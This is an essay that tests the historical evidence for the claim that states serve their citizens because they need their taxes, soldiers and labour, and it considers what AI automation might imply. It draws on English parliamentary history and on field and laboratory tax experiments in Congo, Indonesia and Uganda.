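# Do States Serve Citizens Because They Need Them? The Historical Evidence and What It Says About AI

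## The claim that states serve the people they need

States have existed for about five thousand years, and for most of that time monarchs, priests or small elites ruled them and spent little on ordinary people. Public schools, pensions, health care and elections open to nearly every adult are mostly products of the last two centuries. Scholars have attributed the change to new ideas about equality, to rising incomes, to fear of revolution and to countries copying one another. A further explanation, the dependence claim, is that states grant people rights and services because they need those people's taxes, military service or work. It is meant to explain responsiveness, which is how far a state does what its people want, through political rights, services or both.

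Several writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the claim because of what it implies about the future. If states serve people because they need them to work and fight, we should expect states to serve people less well if machines take over both. This forecast depends on how well the historical evidence supports the claim.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed statement of this claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover by machines. They describe two ways in which people keep a state working for them. People do so explicitly, mainly by voting, and implicitly, because the state cannot function without their labour and thinking and so has to keep them fed, schooled and reasonably willing. The authors suspect that this implicit pressure may matter more than elections.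 Their summary makes a stronger claim, that the fit between social systems and human interests is "stable only because of the necessity of human participation". They add in a footnote that they do not think states satisfy people completely or in every instance.

### Taxes, soldiers, workers and enforcers

Taxes are the first channel. A government that lives on its people's earnings has a reason to want those earnings high, and so to pay for schooling and leave room for skilled work. Kulveit and colleagues follow the political scientist Margaret Levi in arguing that tax collection depends on widespread voluntary compliance, since constant force would cost too much. In another version of the argument, people ask for a say in government in return for paying taxes. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if governments become the main distributors of the wealth that AI produces, citizens will lose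 the influence they have as taxpayers, and the state will gain power over them because they depend on its payments.

Military service works in a similar way. Historians use the term fiscal-military state for a state whose taxes, debt and administration grew mainly to pay for war. Many such states came to rely on conscription, or compulsory military service. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's view that reliance on citizens' money and service drove states towards more inclusive institutions. They argue that an army drawn from the general population has to be motivated, and that this pushed governments to fund schools and extend political rights. The most important of those rights is the franchise, or suffrage, which means both the right to vote and the set of people who have it.

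States also need workers, both in government offices and in the economy they tax. An educated workforce helps a state compete with other countries, which on this account led to mass schooling. The paper's examples are South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education about two generations before democracy arrived. Two success stories don't establish much, and both countries also had a powerful democratic ally and a hostile neighbour.

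The last channel concerns the people who carry out orders. Even a totalitarian ruler needs humans to staff the security services, and Kulveit and colleagues see two ways this restrains him. If a government badly harms the part of the population from which it recruits, its forces may overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Individual soldiers, officials and judges can also refuse an order or soften it. This is partly why Kulveit and colleagues say that autocracies, too, must keep a degree of popular support or at least acquiescence. The other reason is the threat of an uprising, which doesn't depend on the ruler needing anything from the people. He may give bread to a crowd of unemployed men outside the palace because he fears them, even though they supply nothing he needs.

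A ruler's need for people gives them leverage only when they can withhold what he wants. Taxpayers can hide income, conscripts can desert, and workers can strike or move away. If a ruler can easily close off these options, he can take what he needs through labour coercion, which means using force or law instead of pay to make people work or stop them from leaving. The dependence claim therefore also needs to explain when rulers concede and when they coerce, which its proponents often leave implicit.

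Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use economics to reach a similar position in The Intelligence Curse (2025), a series of essays. They argue that states, corporations and other large, powerful organisations care about ordinary people for two reasons. People provide a return through taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power through votes or credible threats. Drago and Laine use the first reason to explain public goods such as schools, roads, reliable courts, free speech and safety nets that let people take risks, because each of these raises what citizens produce. On their account, powerful actors would stop investing in people who no longer provided a return.

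Both works rely on a historical comparison with rentier states, which live mainly on rents from abroad, such as oil sales, instead of taxing their people. A rent is income from owning a resource rather than from producing something with it. Drago and Laine expect AI revenue to affect governments as oil revenue has, and they name their "intelligence curse" after the resource curse, the disputed finding that resource wealth harms growth, democracy or peace. They admit exceptions such as Norway, which was already a stable democracy with high state capacity (the ability to collect taxes, enforce law and carry out decisions) when it found oil, and whose people have done very well. They also accept that fear of revolt has led some oil monarchs to build welare states, but they distrust such concessions because a regime can return to repression later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem,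 meaning that a ruler's promise isn't credible if the ruler could break it once the pressure has passed.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made this argument about medicine in a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that Edge published in 2015. Vaccines and antibiotics reached everybody in the twentieth century, he said, because every person had value as a soldier and a worker, and once most people lack that value, nobody can count on mass medicine continuing. He called this a possibility to take seriously, not a prophecy. His book *Homo Deus* extends the argument to politics. *A frightening world of tomorrow*, a 2019 column in The Philippine Star, says the book describes a future in which humans lose their economic and military usefulness, and economic and political systems therefore stop attaching much value to them.

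One of Harari's own examples fits his argument badly. He told Kahneman that medieval peasant risings all failed because the masses had no power then, and he offered this as a picture of what superfluous people can expect. But medieval lords needed their peasants, who grew the food and handed over what the lords lived on. If the peasants were powerless, then a ruling class can depend on people completely for its income and still ignore them. In a more careful version of Harari's story, the kind of need changed in the nineteenth century, when mass armies and factories brought people together, armed some of them, and required them to be literate and healthy.

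In *When the Robots Rise* (The National Interest, 2016), the political scientists Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk ask whether the owners of machines will honour the claims of their social inferiors once they no longer need them to staff their companies or fight their wars. For most of history, they write, the rich feared democracy, with good reason, because the poor might vote to take their property. From the late nineteenth century, the rich in a few countries began to accept it, partly because industrialists wanted educated workers and large civilian armies needed soldiers with a stake in the society they defended. Drutman and Mounk argue that elites became firm supporters of democracy after the Second World War, when inequality was low and a broad middle class did not want drastic redistribution.

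Their reasoning borrows from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, and a bare version of it is easy to write down. Let *R* be what the elite expects to lose to redistribution under democracy, and *C* what it would cost to hold the people down. The elite accepts democracy when

*R* < *C*.

Need affects the formula through *C*. A general strike costs a factory owner more than it costs the owner of an automated plant, and repression is harder when the soldiers who must carry it out sympathise with the crowd. Automation would lower *C*, and if it also widened inequality it would raise *R*. Both changes would work against democracy. In the formula, factors other than need can also favour democracy. A growing middle class lowers *R* even if nobody is needed more than before, and better organised protest raises *C* whether or not the protesters have jobs.

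### Three readings of "because"

"States serve people because they need them" can mean at least three things, and the evidence against one may be harmless to another.

On the strictest reading need is necessary: where a state does not need people, it will not serve them. Another reading makes need sufficient, so that a state which needs people will end up serving them. The weakest reading is about odds. Need makes responsiveness more likely, other things being equal:

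P(responsive | high need) > P(responsive | low need),

and it does so as a cause, rather than merely turning up in the same places.

| Reading | What refutes it | What leaves it standing |
|---|---|---|
| Need is necessary | A state gives rights or services to people it does not need, and goes on doing so | A state needs people and denies them rights |
| Need is sufficient | A state needs people and goes on denying them rights and services | A state serves people it does not need |
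| Need raises the odds | A fair comparison in which states that need people more treat them no better | Any single exception |

The sufficient reading, that need always produces responsiveness, faces obvious counterexamples. Rulers depended on peasants for five thousand years, and slaveholders depended on slaves, but neither dependence reliably produced responsiveness. The reading is also irrelevant to AI, because even if it were true, nothing would follow from it about what happens when need disappears. Rain always wets the street, but the street can also be wet on a clear day if someone has used a hose. A forecast that people will lose out therefore needs one of the other two readings.

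The summary by Kulveit and colleagues uses the phrase "only because", which implies that states would not serve people they did not need. Their section on states mostly uses softer language about drivers and incentives. Harari's claims vary in the same way. In Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), the transcript of a talk in New York, he describes a future class with no military or economic usefulness and "therefore" no political power. Earlier in the talk, he said he was not much worried about the Swedes, because a country with their welfare tradition would probably tax the big companies and pay out something like a basic income. If Sweden would look after people it does not need, then states can serve people without needing them. Drago and Laine make the same exception for Norway.

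The odds reading is the one these writers can defend, so it is the fairest one to test. But it requires them to estimate how much the odds change. To use invented numbers, if losing the need for people cut the chance of a responsive state from 80 per cent to 75, the dependence claim would be true, but the alarm about AI would be hard to justify. If the chance fell from 80 per cent to 20, the alarm would be about right.

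### Rights and services

Political rights let people choose, criticise and remove those who govern them. Services include schools, clinics and pensions. A state can provide one without the other. At the Carnegie Council, Harari said that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built large systems of education, health and welfare because their leaders needed millions of fit soldiers and capable workers. Neither regime let those people vote it out of office. Taken at face value, this example supports the claim that states provide services to the people they need, but counts against the claim that they also give those people political rights. In the United States, by contrast, most white men could vote by the 1850s, but the federal government did not set up general old-age pensions until 1935.

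A ruler who provides clinics because he wants healthy recruits can close them when he stops recruiting. If people can vote, they can at least punish a government that tries to close them. Rights such as the vote are therefore one answer to the commitment problem, although rulers have also taken rights away.

Not every service a state provides follows from its need for people. A government that wants productive workers has a clear reason to teach and vaccinate children. It has much less reason to support people too old to work, unless the promise of support keeps younger people loyal. If states spend heavily on the old and the severely disabled, anyone who argues that states serve people out of economic need has to account for that spending.

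### What a historical test requires

No state has ever managed without people. Kulveit and colleagues note that the implicit pressure this creates is hard to recognise because nobody has seen its absence. The claim can therefore be tested only by comparing cases where states needed people more with cases where they needed them less. Need varies between countries. The Intelligence Curse, for example, puts oil's share of state revenue at about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Need also varies over time, as when a war begins or an army replaces conscripts with professionals. The sharpest comparisons may be between groups inside one country, because states need different groups for different things. If the claim is right, conscription should favour young men, and a land tax should favour landowners. A ruler who needs only enforcers should look after the police before anyone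 else. If benefits go instead to groups that supply nothing in particular, they have some other cause. Researchers can occasionally get better evidence from an experiment, by taxing some people at random and observing what they demand.

A correlation between high taxes and responsive government would be weak evidence that need makes states responsive, because responsiveness may be what allows states to tax more. People pay more willingly when they trust a government and have a say in how it spends, and they may also fight harder for it. Levi's point about voluntary compliance, which Kulveit and colleagues use to show that states depend on citizens, equally supports the reverse explanation that responsive states can tax and conscript more. Knowing which change came first helps, but better evidence comes from a change in need that the government did not cause, such as an oil discovery or a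 neighbour's invasion.

Rival causes are harder to rule out because they tend to occur in the same years. Industry created demand for workers, but it also created a middle class and crowded cities where protests could form quickly. When many countries widened the franchise at the end of the First World War, they had just conscripted millions of men, but they had also just seen a revolution in Russia, and suffrage movements had been campaigning for decades. Diffusion, the spread of a policy or right from country to country by imitation, pressure or shared norms, adds a statistical problem. If twenty governments copied one pioneer, a researcher who counts twenty-one confirmations of the dependence claim has closer to one independent observation.

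Fear of revolt is the hardest rival explanation to separate from need, because states often fear the same people they need, such as armed conscripts. The two causes can be told apart where needed people are too scattered or too closely guarded to rebel, and where a dangerous crowd has no economic value. They also have different implications for people who lose their jobs to machines. If states served people mainly out of fear, these workers would keep some leverage for as long as they could frighten a government, which would depend on surveillance and policing rather than employment.

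Even if the evidence showed that need caused a right to appear, something else may keep it in place, since courts, parties and habits grow up around a right and the people who hold it will defend it. Harari said in 2017 that the best armies had already stopped needing ordinary men in large numbers. If he was right, part of the claim can already be tested by looking at what has happened to those men's votes and pensions.

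## England's Parliament and taxes for war

England is the standard example of a ruler giving people a say because he needed their money. In the usual story, kings wanted money for wars, the people who had it demanded something in return, and Parliament grew out of those demands. The American colonists turned this exchange into a principle with their slogan "no taxation without representation".

People expected medieval English kings to run the government on income from their own lands and customary dues, and to ask for taxes only for exceptional needs, usually war. King John took more than his barons would tolerate. After he lost a war in France they rebelled, and in 1215 he granted Magna Carta, which made promises about courts, property and administration and required "common counsel" before he levied certain taxes. His son Henry III wanted money for campaigns abroad, but the barons refused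 all ten grants he requested after 1237. In 1295 Edward I summoned the Model Parliament, in which elected knights and townsmen joined the great lords. *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (Boucoyannis, 2015) reports that by 1400 Parliament had asked kings forty times to reconfirm Magna Carta when they wanted taxes, though the article rejects the usual story.

### Why a king would bargain at all

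In Charles Tilly's account, a prince fights rivals for territory, and to fight he needs men, food and money, which he takes from the people he controls. To do this regularly, he needs tax collectors, courts and account keepers. He also has to disarm or buy off the local lords who might take these things first. The offices left over from one war make the next one easier to pay for. Tilly compared the result to a protection racket, because the prince charges his subjects for safety from dangers he partly creates. In this account, people gained rights where they fought the collectors hard enough that rulers conceded guarantees, assemblies and courts of appeal.

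Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) explains why even a strong ruler might prefer to ask for taxes rather than take them by force. Dincecco and Wang (2022), in *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*, quote her starting point that revenue limits how far anyone can extend his rule. Since constant force is costly, rulers want what Levi called quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people choose to pay but know the state will punish them if they don't. People are more willing to pay when they expect the ruler to keep his side of the deal and their neighbours to pay as well. An assembly helps with both, because the ruler has to say what the money is for and each taxpayer can see that others have agreed. Levi thought that English kings bargained from a weaker position than French ones and therefore conceded more.

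Neither theory settles whose consent is worth most to a king. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue that a government gains more from deferring to people the more easily they can move their wealth. A small example with invented numbers shows why. A landowner and a merchant each have a taxable income of £100. The land stays where it is, so a tax rate of *t* brings in 100*t* from the landowner whatever he thinks of the king. The merchant moves part of his business abroad as the rate rises, and from him the king collects

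100 × *t* × (1 − 2*t*).

The king raises the most, £12.50, at a rate of 25 per cent. Now suppose he adopts the merchant's favourite policy, say by sending warships to escort convoys, and this halves the merchant's readiness to leave. The formula becomes 100 × *t* × (1 − *t*), which peaks at £25 with a rate of 50 per cent. By pleasing the merchant, the king has doubled what he can get from him. He would have gained nothing by pleasing the landowner, who cannot move his land.

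Bates and Lien were motivated by the rise of European parliaments, and they offered their model as a guide to both the origins and the limits of democracy. In the example, the limit is that a man who can't withdraw his wealth gets no say. But the model has an obvious problem as an account of how the English Parliament began, because the lords who mattered most there in the thirteenth century held land, which can't be withdrawn.

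### Kings who looked for other money

The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, tried hard to avoid depending on Parliament. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how they raised money without it. James I and Charles I sold off the Crown's remaining lands, which raised cash but left less income for every later year. They also sold monopolies over existing trades, and sold so many peerages that the number of lay lords doubled. James offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to limit the number, but then sold more at lower prices, down to £220 by 1622.

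The Crown also forced people to lend it money. In 1617 James borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. After the year he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders then received no interest for several years, had to accept another renewal each year, and got their money back in 1628. The Crown called such payments loans because it needed Parliament's consent for taxes.

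By the 1630s new customs duties had nearly made Charles solvent, and he ruled for eleven years without calling a Parliament. He summoned one in 1640, when he needed money to fight the Scots. That year his government also seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety. Civil war followed in 1642. Within a few decades in one country, Parliament's leverage had risen and fallen with the king's need for its money, as the dependence claim predicts. Yet Charles didn't become more obliging at first, and when Parliament withheld money to extract concessions, the Crown searched harder for something else to take. North and Weingast also doubt that the opposition would have won if the king had possessed a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did.

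### The settlement of 1689

The monarchy fell but returned in 1660, and the restored kings soon quarrelled with their subjects again. James II reorganised the boroughs that elected members of Parliament to shut out his opponents, then turned on his own supporters. In 1688 both groups combined to remove him, and Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary on conditions. The Crown could no longer raise taxes, suspend laws or dismiss judges on its own authority. In an open exchange of money for political power, the parliamentary side agreed to provide enough tax revenue, and William got the war he wanted against France.

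North and Weingast see it as a solution to the commitment problem. A king who borrows has some reason to repay, because he may want to borrow again. Let *D* be what he saves by defaulting, *V* what access to new loans is worth to him each year from next year on, and δ the weight he puts on any year relative to the one before. He repays if

δ*V* / (1 − δ) ≥ *D*.

Take a debt of £100,000 and let future credit be worth £20,000 a year. A secure king with δ = 0.9 values that credit at £180,000 and repays. A king who thinks he may lose his throne in a war has less use for later years. With δ = 0.5 the credit is worth only £20,000 to him, and he defaults. Lenders can foresee this, so they lend little and charge a lot, at exactly the moment when the king is most desperate. If they can impose a further loss *P* on a king who cheats them, the condition becomes

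δ*V* / (1 − δ) + *P* ≥ *D*,

and *P* still counts when the king is frightened. After 1689 he couldn't change the terms of a loan without Parliament's consent, and he knew that his subjects had removed two kings in forty years. Fear of revolt therefore helped to hold the settlement together, alongside the need for money.

A lender can also lose protection when the king finds somebody else to borrow from. North and Weingast report that medieval rulers mostly honoured their debts, but repudiated them on a large scale when a second and more plentiful source of funds appeared. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. According to Boucoyannis, Jewish wealth amounted to a third of the coinage circulating in the kingdom in the 1240s. By 1258 the Crown had taxed away over half of the community's capital, and in 1290, when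 little was left to take, Edward expelled them all. Parliament had asked for the expulsion in return for the largest tax of his reign. The Crown had treated English Jews brutally even while it needed their money, which is evidence against any claim that need is sufficient for decent treatment. But it treated them worse once it no longer needed their money, which fits the view that losing that need makes things worse.

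After the settlement, England's spending and debt rose faster than ever before. The figures below come from North and Weingast, who warn that the pre-Revolution ones are rough.

| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 |
| 1750 | 7.2 | 78.0 |

Prices in 1750 were slightly lower than in 1688, so inflation explains none of the increase. The government paid 14 per cent interest on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, but by the 1730s it was borrowing at 3 per cent. Parliament tied each new loan to a particular tax. In 1694 it let a group of lenders incorporate as the Bank of England, which couldn't lend to the Crown without Parliament's explicit consent. John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* popularized the term "fiscal-military state" for the Britain that grew out of these arrangements.

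Scholars still dispute how much of this the constitution caused. Sussman and Yafeh (2002), in *Constitutions and commitment*, find that British interest rates stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century, fluctuated with political instability and moved in tandem with Dutch rates. If Dutch rates fell too, Parliament did not cause all of the fall in London. They also say that British debt remained low for nearly a century after the settlement, which is hard to reconcile with North and Weingast's estimate that it had reached roughly a year's national income by 1720. In Cox's (2012) account of the argument, access to credit changed at the Revolution, but many other indicators show no sharp break.

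In *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, Stasavage (2001) doubts that dividing power is enough to make a government's promises credible. A parliament full of landowners might willingly cheat bondholders, because landowners' taxes pay the interest on the bonds. Lenders are safe only if someone with a veto supports them, which depends on parties and coalitions. In England the Whigs, the party closest to commercial interests, often supplied that protection. On this view, the settlement protected the people who financed the state as long as their allies held power.

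### Armies without assemblies

France and Prussia also needed enormous sums for war, and their rulers raised them while pushing national assemblies aside. The French Estates-General did not meet between 1614 and 1789. In Brandenburg, the core of the later Prussian state, the estates voted the elector money for an army in 1653, and in return he confirmed the landlords' powers over their peasants. He never called a full diet again. This was a bargain over taxes, but it benefited the nobles and left the peasants under their control.

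The best figures for comparing these states come from Karaman and Pamuk's *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, which converts the central tax revenues of eleven states into silver. From the middle of the sixteenth century to the end of the eighteenth, revenue per head grew more than twentyfold in England and sevenfold in France. Because prices and wages in silver differed between countries, the paper also expresses tax per head in days of an unskilled city worker's pay. In the early sixteenth century, most states collected five days' wages or less. By the late eighteenth, England and France were both in a group that took between ten and fifteen, so a French king could evidently reach the English range without asking a national assembly for consent. The Dutch Republic took more than twenty, while Poland-Lithuania and the Ottoman Empire still took fewer than five.

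Brian Downing, whose argument Karaman and Pamuk summarise, thought that heavy fighting destroyed representative government. Where war was long and close by, authoritarian rulers were better at mobilising men and money, and assemblies collapsed. Assemblies survived under lighter military pressure. This reverses the dependence claim, since the rulers who needed their people most gave them the least say. It also attributes English liberty to geography, because England was on an island and could put off having a large army.

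Karaman and Pamuk tested the competing ideas on nine great powers and Venice between 1500 and 1799. War and urbanisation were both associated with higher revenue, after adjusting for wages. Representation made no reliable difference, either alone or combined with war, so the results support neither Downing nor those who expected the opposite. A pattern for representation appeared only when they considered it together with both war and urbanisation. Under the pressure of war, representative governments raised more in urban, commercial economies, and authoritarian governments raised more in rural ones.

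Their explanation is based on what the rich wanted. Rural landlords used force to extract income from peasants and didn't want to hand control of that force to a central army, so they used assemblies to organise resistance. Urban merchants stood to gain from wars over trade and colonies, and their capital was harder for officials to seize than land, so an assembly was a convenient place for them to agree on taxes. This is close to Bates and Lien's reasoning, and it helps explain why England and the Dutch Republic raised money through assemblies, Prussia and Russia raised it without them, and Poland-Lithuania kept its assembly and collapsed. The evidence isn't strong. The combined effect is statistically significant at the lenient 10 per cent level in five of the six main versions of the analysis, and narrowly misses that level in the sixth, which leaves out Sweden, Prussia and Russia.

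France might still partly support the idea of a tax bargain, because the king's need for money did eventually bring back the Estates-General. The royal treasury ran out of money in 1788, and Louis XVI called the assembly for the following year. But French subjects had paid for 175 years of wars since it last met, and a bargain that took so long to work would have been of little use to them.

### Parliament as a duty

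Boucoyannis argues that English kings were already unusually strong when they created Parliament, and that it worked because they could force people to come to it. On this view, the usual story, that kings created Parliament because they were weak and had to ask for money, gets the order of events wrong.

Her case starts with King John. Between 1199 and 1216 he raised more than six times as much, after inflation, as his predecessor had raised over thirty years. He could do this because his father, Henry II, had rebuilt the royal courts and administration. Magna Carta was a reaction to a king who had been able to take too much for nearly two decades. Only two of its sixty-three articles dealt with taxation, and the later reissues dropped both. She reads the forty reconfirmations as a record of failure, because kings kept breaking the promises and Parliament had to ask again, while the Crown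 continued to collect taxes.

Attendance at Parliament was compulsory. The king summoned his great landholders, and a lord who stayed away without permission faced penalties. From the middle of the thirteenth century, the king sometimes also ordered counties and towns to send representatives with full powers to bind the people at home. This requirement came from Roman law, where a client gave such powers to the agent who appeared for him in court. It helped the king because a county whose agent had accepted a tax could not reject it later. The communities also had to pay for the trip, and a knight's daily expenses could be double his daily wage for military service.

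Much of Parliament's business had little to do with money. Parliament was also a high court, to which people brought disputes about land and inheritance. Kings demanded taxes irregularly, because they fought wars irregularly, but their subjects wanted justice all the time. According to *Medieval Institutions*, Boucoyannis's summary of her later book, tax accounts for at most a third of the meetings of the English Parliament and the French Estates-General before 1350, and for only 15 per cent in the two decades before 1295. She argues that an institution that met only when the king was short of money would have remained occasional.

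The English Crown's power over its nobles set it apart from other European monarchies. From biographical records of 317 nobles, Boucoyannis estimates that before Parliament emerged, the Crown had confiscated land from at least 44 per cent of them for breaking their feudal obligations. English kings taxed nobles as well as everyone below them, so the most powerful people in the country had a reason to attend Parliament, where the king negotiated taxes. French nobles were largely exempt and had no such reason to attend the Estates-General, which declined as their tax privileges became more firmly established, according to her book *Kings as Judges* (2021). Towns in León, Catalonia and Portugal sent representatives earlier than English towns did, but towns alone could not restrain a king. Bargaining was common across Europe, as *Kings as Judges* also points out, so it can't explain why England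 turned out differently.

Defenders of the bargain can accept most of this and still keep an important part of their argument. Boucoyannis is explaining how representation began, and she accepts that bargaining may matter a great deal for how long an assembly survives and whom it later includes. She treats 1688 as an extension of rights to broader groups. The dependence claim covers those later stages too, so a strong objection to its account of the thirteenth century does only limited damage to its account of the seventeenth. Her own explanation also depends on taxes. Nobles who paid wanted control over a king who could make them pay, while those who didn't pay were content to leave him alone. But she rejects the idea that a weak king bought consent. In her account, the demand for a say comes after the tax. Researchers have since looked for this sequence among modern taxpayers.

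Defenders can also point to times when royal weakness seemed to matter. Kokkonen, Møller and Sundell found that parliaments met more often while a king was still a child. Boucoyannis replies that frequent meetings don't make a parliament strong, since members may keep meeting because they can't agree, and that assemblies lasted only where capable kings ruled before and after the child. Her reply is reasonable, but it leaves room for a combined account in which strong kings built an effective government and their subjects gained control over it when a king was young, defeated or short of money. John made his concessions after a defeat in France, when he was desperate for funds. The Crown's strength explains why there was an effective government to bargain over, but it doesn't by itself explain why he made those concessions.

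### Who sat and who paid

All of these bargains involved only a small part of the population. North and Weingast say that Parliament represented wealth holders, and Karaman and Pamuk describe European politics before the nineteenth century as a game among elites that excluded the masses. In the English counties a man needed freehold land worth forty shillings a year to vote, and the rules varied from borough to borough. Women and most men did not vote, even after the Reform Act of 1832.

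People without a vote still paid taxes. The taxes that backed the new loans were largely customs duties, duties on coal, and excises, which are taxes on goods produced at home, such as beer. Anyone who bought the goods bore these taxes, and part of the proceeds went as interest to people rich enough to lend. The government needed money from both beer drinkers and lenders, but lenders could refuse to lend, while drinkers could not withhold the tax on the beer they bought because excise officers collected it from the brewer.

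## Experiments on whether taxed citizens demand more

The people who paid English kings the largest sums were richer and better organised than their neighbours, and might have demanded a say in government anyway. Since about 2010, researchers have addressed this problem by running experiments in which they pick at random who pays.

Writers often conflate the claim that taxed people demand more from their government with the claim that governments which rely on taxes deliver more. Neither implies the other, since a government can ignore demands or build schools that nobody asked for. Almost all the experiments measure demand. The best evidence on delivery comes from Brazilian municipalities, where the researcher could not measure demand.

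### A property tax in Kananga

*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) tests whether people demand more of a say when a state starts to tax them. It studies a property tax campaign in Kananga, a city of about a million people and the capital of Kasaï Central province in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2015 the national government unexpectedly split up the country's provinces, and Kasaï Central lost a territory rich in diamonds and, according to its finance minister, 40 per cent of its revenue. The governor turned to the property tax, which officials had never tried to collect from ordinary households.

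Weigel divided a satellite map of the city into 431 neighbourhoods and grouped them by location and estimated population. In 2016, collectors visited 253 neighbourhoods chosen at random within these groups, leaving the other 178 for the following year. They went door to door, recorded each owner, wrote a taxpayer number on the wall and asked for the money on the spot. Most owners owed about $2, roughly a day's income for the median household. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were supposed to pay at the tax ministry, and almost nobody did. Every fifth property in both sets of neighbourhoods received a flier about the tax, so the comparison separates the effect of the collector's visit from the effect of hearing about the campaign.

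Violence in early 2017 forced Weigel to drop a district of 71 neighbourhoods, and four others had no homes to survey. In the remaining 356, the campaign raised the share of owners who paid the tax from 0.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent. Their payments provided nearly 5 per cent of the province's revenue.

Congo had cancelled its elections, so Weigel measured political participation by counting who attended town hall meetings and who submitted evaluations of the government. The provincial government held five meetings about taxes and spending, chaired by the finance minister and the head of the tax ministry. Survey staff invited people from both taxed and untaxed neighbourhoods. They also handed out anonymous evaluation forms, which people could drop in a locked box in the city centre. Taking part usually meant paying for a motorcycle taxi and giving up some working time. Weigel estimated that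 this cost the average participant about a day's household income.

| Form of participation | Share in untaxed neighbourhoods | Increase caused by the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a meeting | 17% | 4.5 points |
| Returned a form | 9.9% | 2.4 points |
| Did at least one | 16% | 5.0 points |
| Did both | 3.5% | 2.7 points |

The first row covers only the 1,934 people whom staff surveyed before the violence ended the meetings. The other rows cover all 2,913.

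The share of people who participated in either way rose by nearly a third, although about four in five people in taxed neighbourhoods still did neither. The result for the forms alone is less certain, because it narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent level of significance once Weigel corrects for testing two outcomes. The effect did not fade during the study, which measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits. But some of the new engagement may have replaced older kinds. People in taxed neighbourhoods reported no more interest in national politics, and they had less to do with the local chiefs who organise repairs and other services.

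Weigel also considered whether people participated simply because they were annoyed that collectors had come to them first. If so, those living near an untaxed neighbourhood should have participated more than those further away, but they did not.

### Why a visit from a collector might matter

In Kananga, registered households that paid were no more likely to participate than those that didn't, and 86 per cent of the participants from taxed neighbourhoods had avoided paying. This counts against the explanation that people who have paid feel the money is theirs and want to see what happens to it. Registration itself was associated with higher participation.

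Weigel thinks bargaining fits this pattern best. A household on the register can withhold its tax, so it makes sense for it to state its demands before it pays. In 34 per cent of the comments at the meetings, people explicitly linked paying taxes to better government. One participant asked why the people of Lukonga should pay "when the roads are in such disastrous condition".

Bargaining can't be the whole explanation, because some people came to the meetings after paying, when they could no longer threaten to refuse that year's tax. The campaign may also have persuaded people that the government had become capable enough to be worth influencing. People in taxed neighbourhoods thought the government knew more about taxpayers and that less of the money would go missing. But people in untaxed neighbourhoods who lived near the campaign, and could watch the collectors, did not participate more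 than others.

The evidence that paying doesn't matter is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. Weigel randomised which neighbourhoods the collectors visited, but households chose whether to pay. The estimate is also imprecise. Its margin of error allows for payers participating anywhere from about six percentage points more than non-payers to somewhat over six points less.

If bargaining is the main explanation, the people of Kananga had leverage both because the government needed the money and because they could refuse to pay. The government rarely imposed the official penalties for nonpayment on households.

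### Taxes compared with windfalls

Other researchers have compared taxes with windfalls, which are money a government receives without taxing its own people, such as oil income, foreign aid or grants from a higher level of government. In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) ran an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, a resource-rich district of Java whose government depends on transfers from the central government. People in the tax group paid a simulated tax to the district and heard what share of its budget came from taxes. Those in the windfall group paid nothing and heard what share came from windfalls. Paler then used a survey and a postcard campaign to see who would take political action.

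The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and to act against the incumbent district head, but there was little evidence that its members became more willing to take part in politics in general. Paler also gave some people in both groups information about how the district spent its money. Among those who received it, the windfall group cared just as much about misused revenue as the tax group. This suggests that a government funded by windfalls benefits when people don't look closely at its accounts, and that publishing the accounts might have some of the same effect as taxation.

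FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in an online record of replications, reports that a team reran Paler's analysis in 2022 with her data and code. The team reproduced seven of the eight claims it checked. This tested the calculations, so it doesn't tell us whether people elsewhere would behave the same way.

In Uganda, Martin looked for a psychological reason why taxes might make people more demanding. Her paper, *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (2016), starts from the finding that people mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it. Write λ for how many times more a loss matters than an equal gain, *x* for the money a leader keeps for himself, and *c* for the trouble of punishing him. A citizen who has paid no tax sees the money as a gain she has missed, and punishes the leader if

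*x* > *c*.

A taxed citizen wants her own earnings back, and punishes him if

λ*x* > *c*.

With invented values of *x* = 100, *c* = 150 and λ = 2, only the taxed citizen takes the trouble.

Martin tested this with laboratory games in which one player controlled a common fund and others could pay to punish him. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda*, 371 residents of Kampala took part in 2012 and 2013. Taxation raised players' willingness to punish by 12 per cent overall, and by 30 per cent in the group with the most experience of paying real taxes. In a separate survey experiment, she found that taxation made politically active Ugandans more willing to punish corruption. This finding does not extend to Ugandans in general, and politically active people were probably the easiest to influence.

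Martin later developed a broader theory with Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner and Daniel Nielson. In *Owning It*, they argue that people expect more from a government when they feel that public money belongs to them. They report that laboratory games in Uganda and Ghana and a nationally representative survey experiment in Uganda all support this. If they are right, taxation is only one way to make people demanding. A government, a newspaper or an opposition party might also do it by persuading people that they own the country's oil.

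These results are hard to reconcile with Kananga, where paying made no visible difference. Part of the explanation may be that the experimenter takes the tax automatically in the games, so players can't bargain by refusing to pay until the leader behaves better. The games therefore show that a tax can make people more demanding even when they can't withhold it, but players risk nothing by punishing a leader whose role ends with the session.

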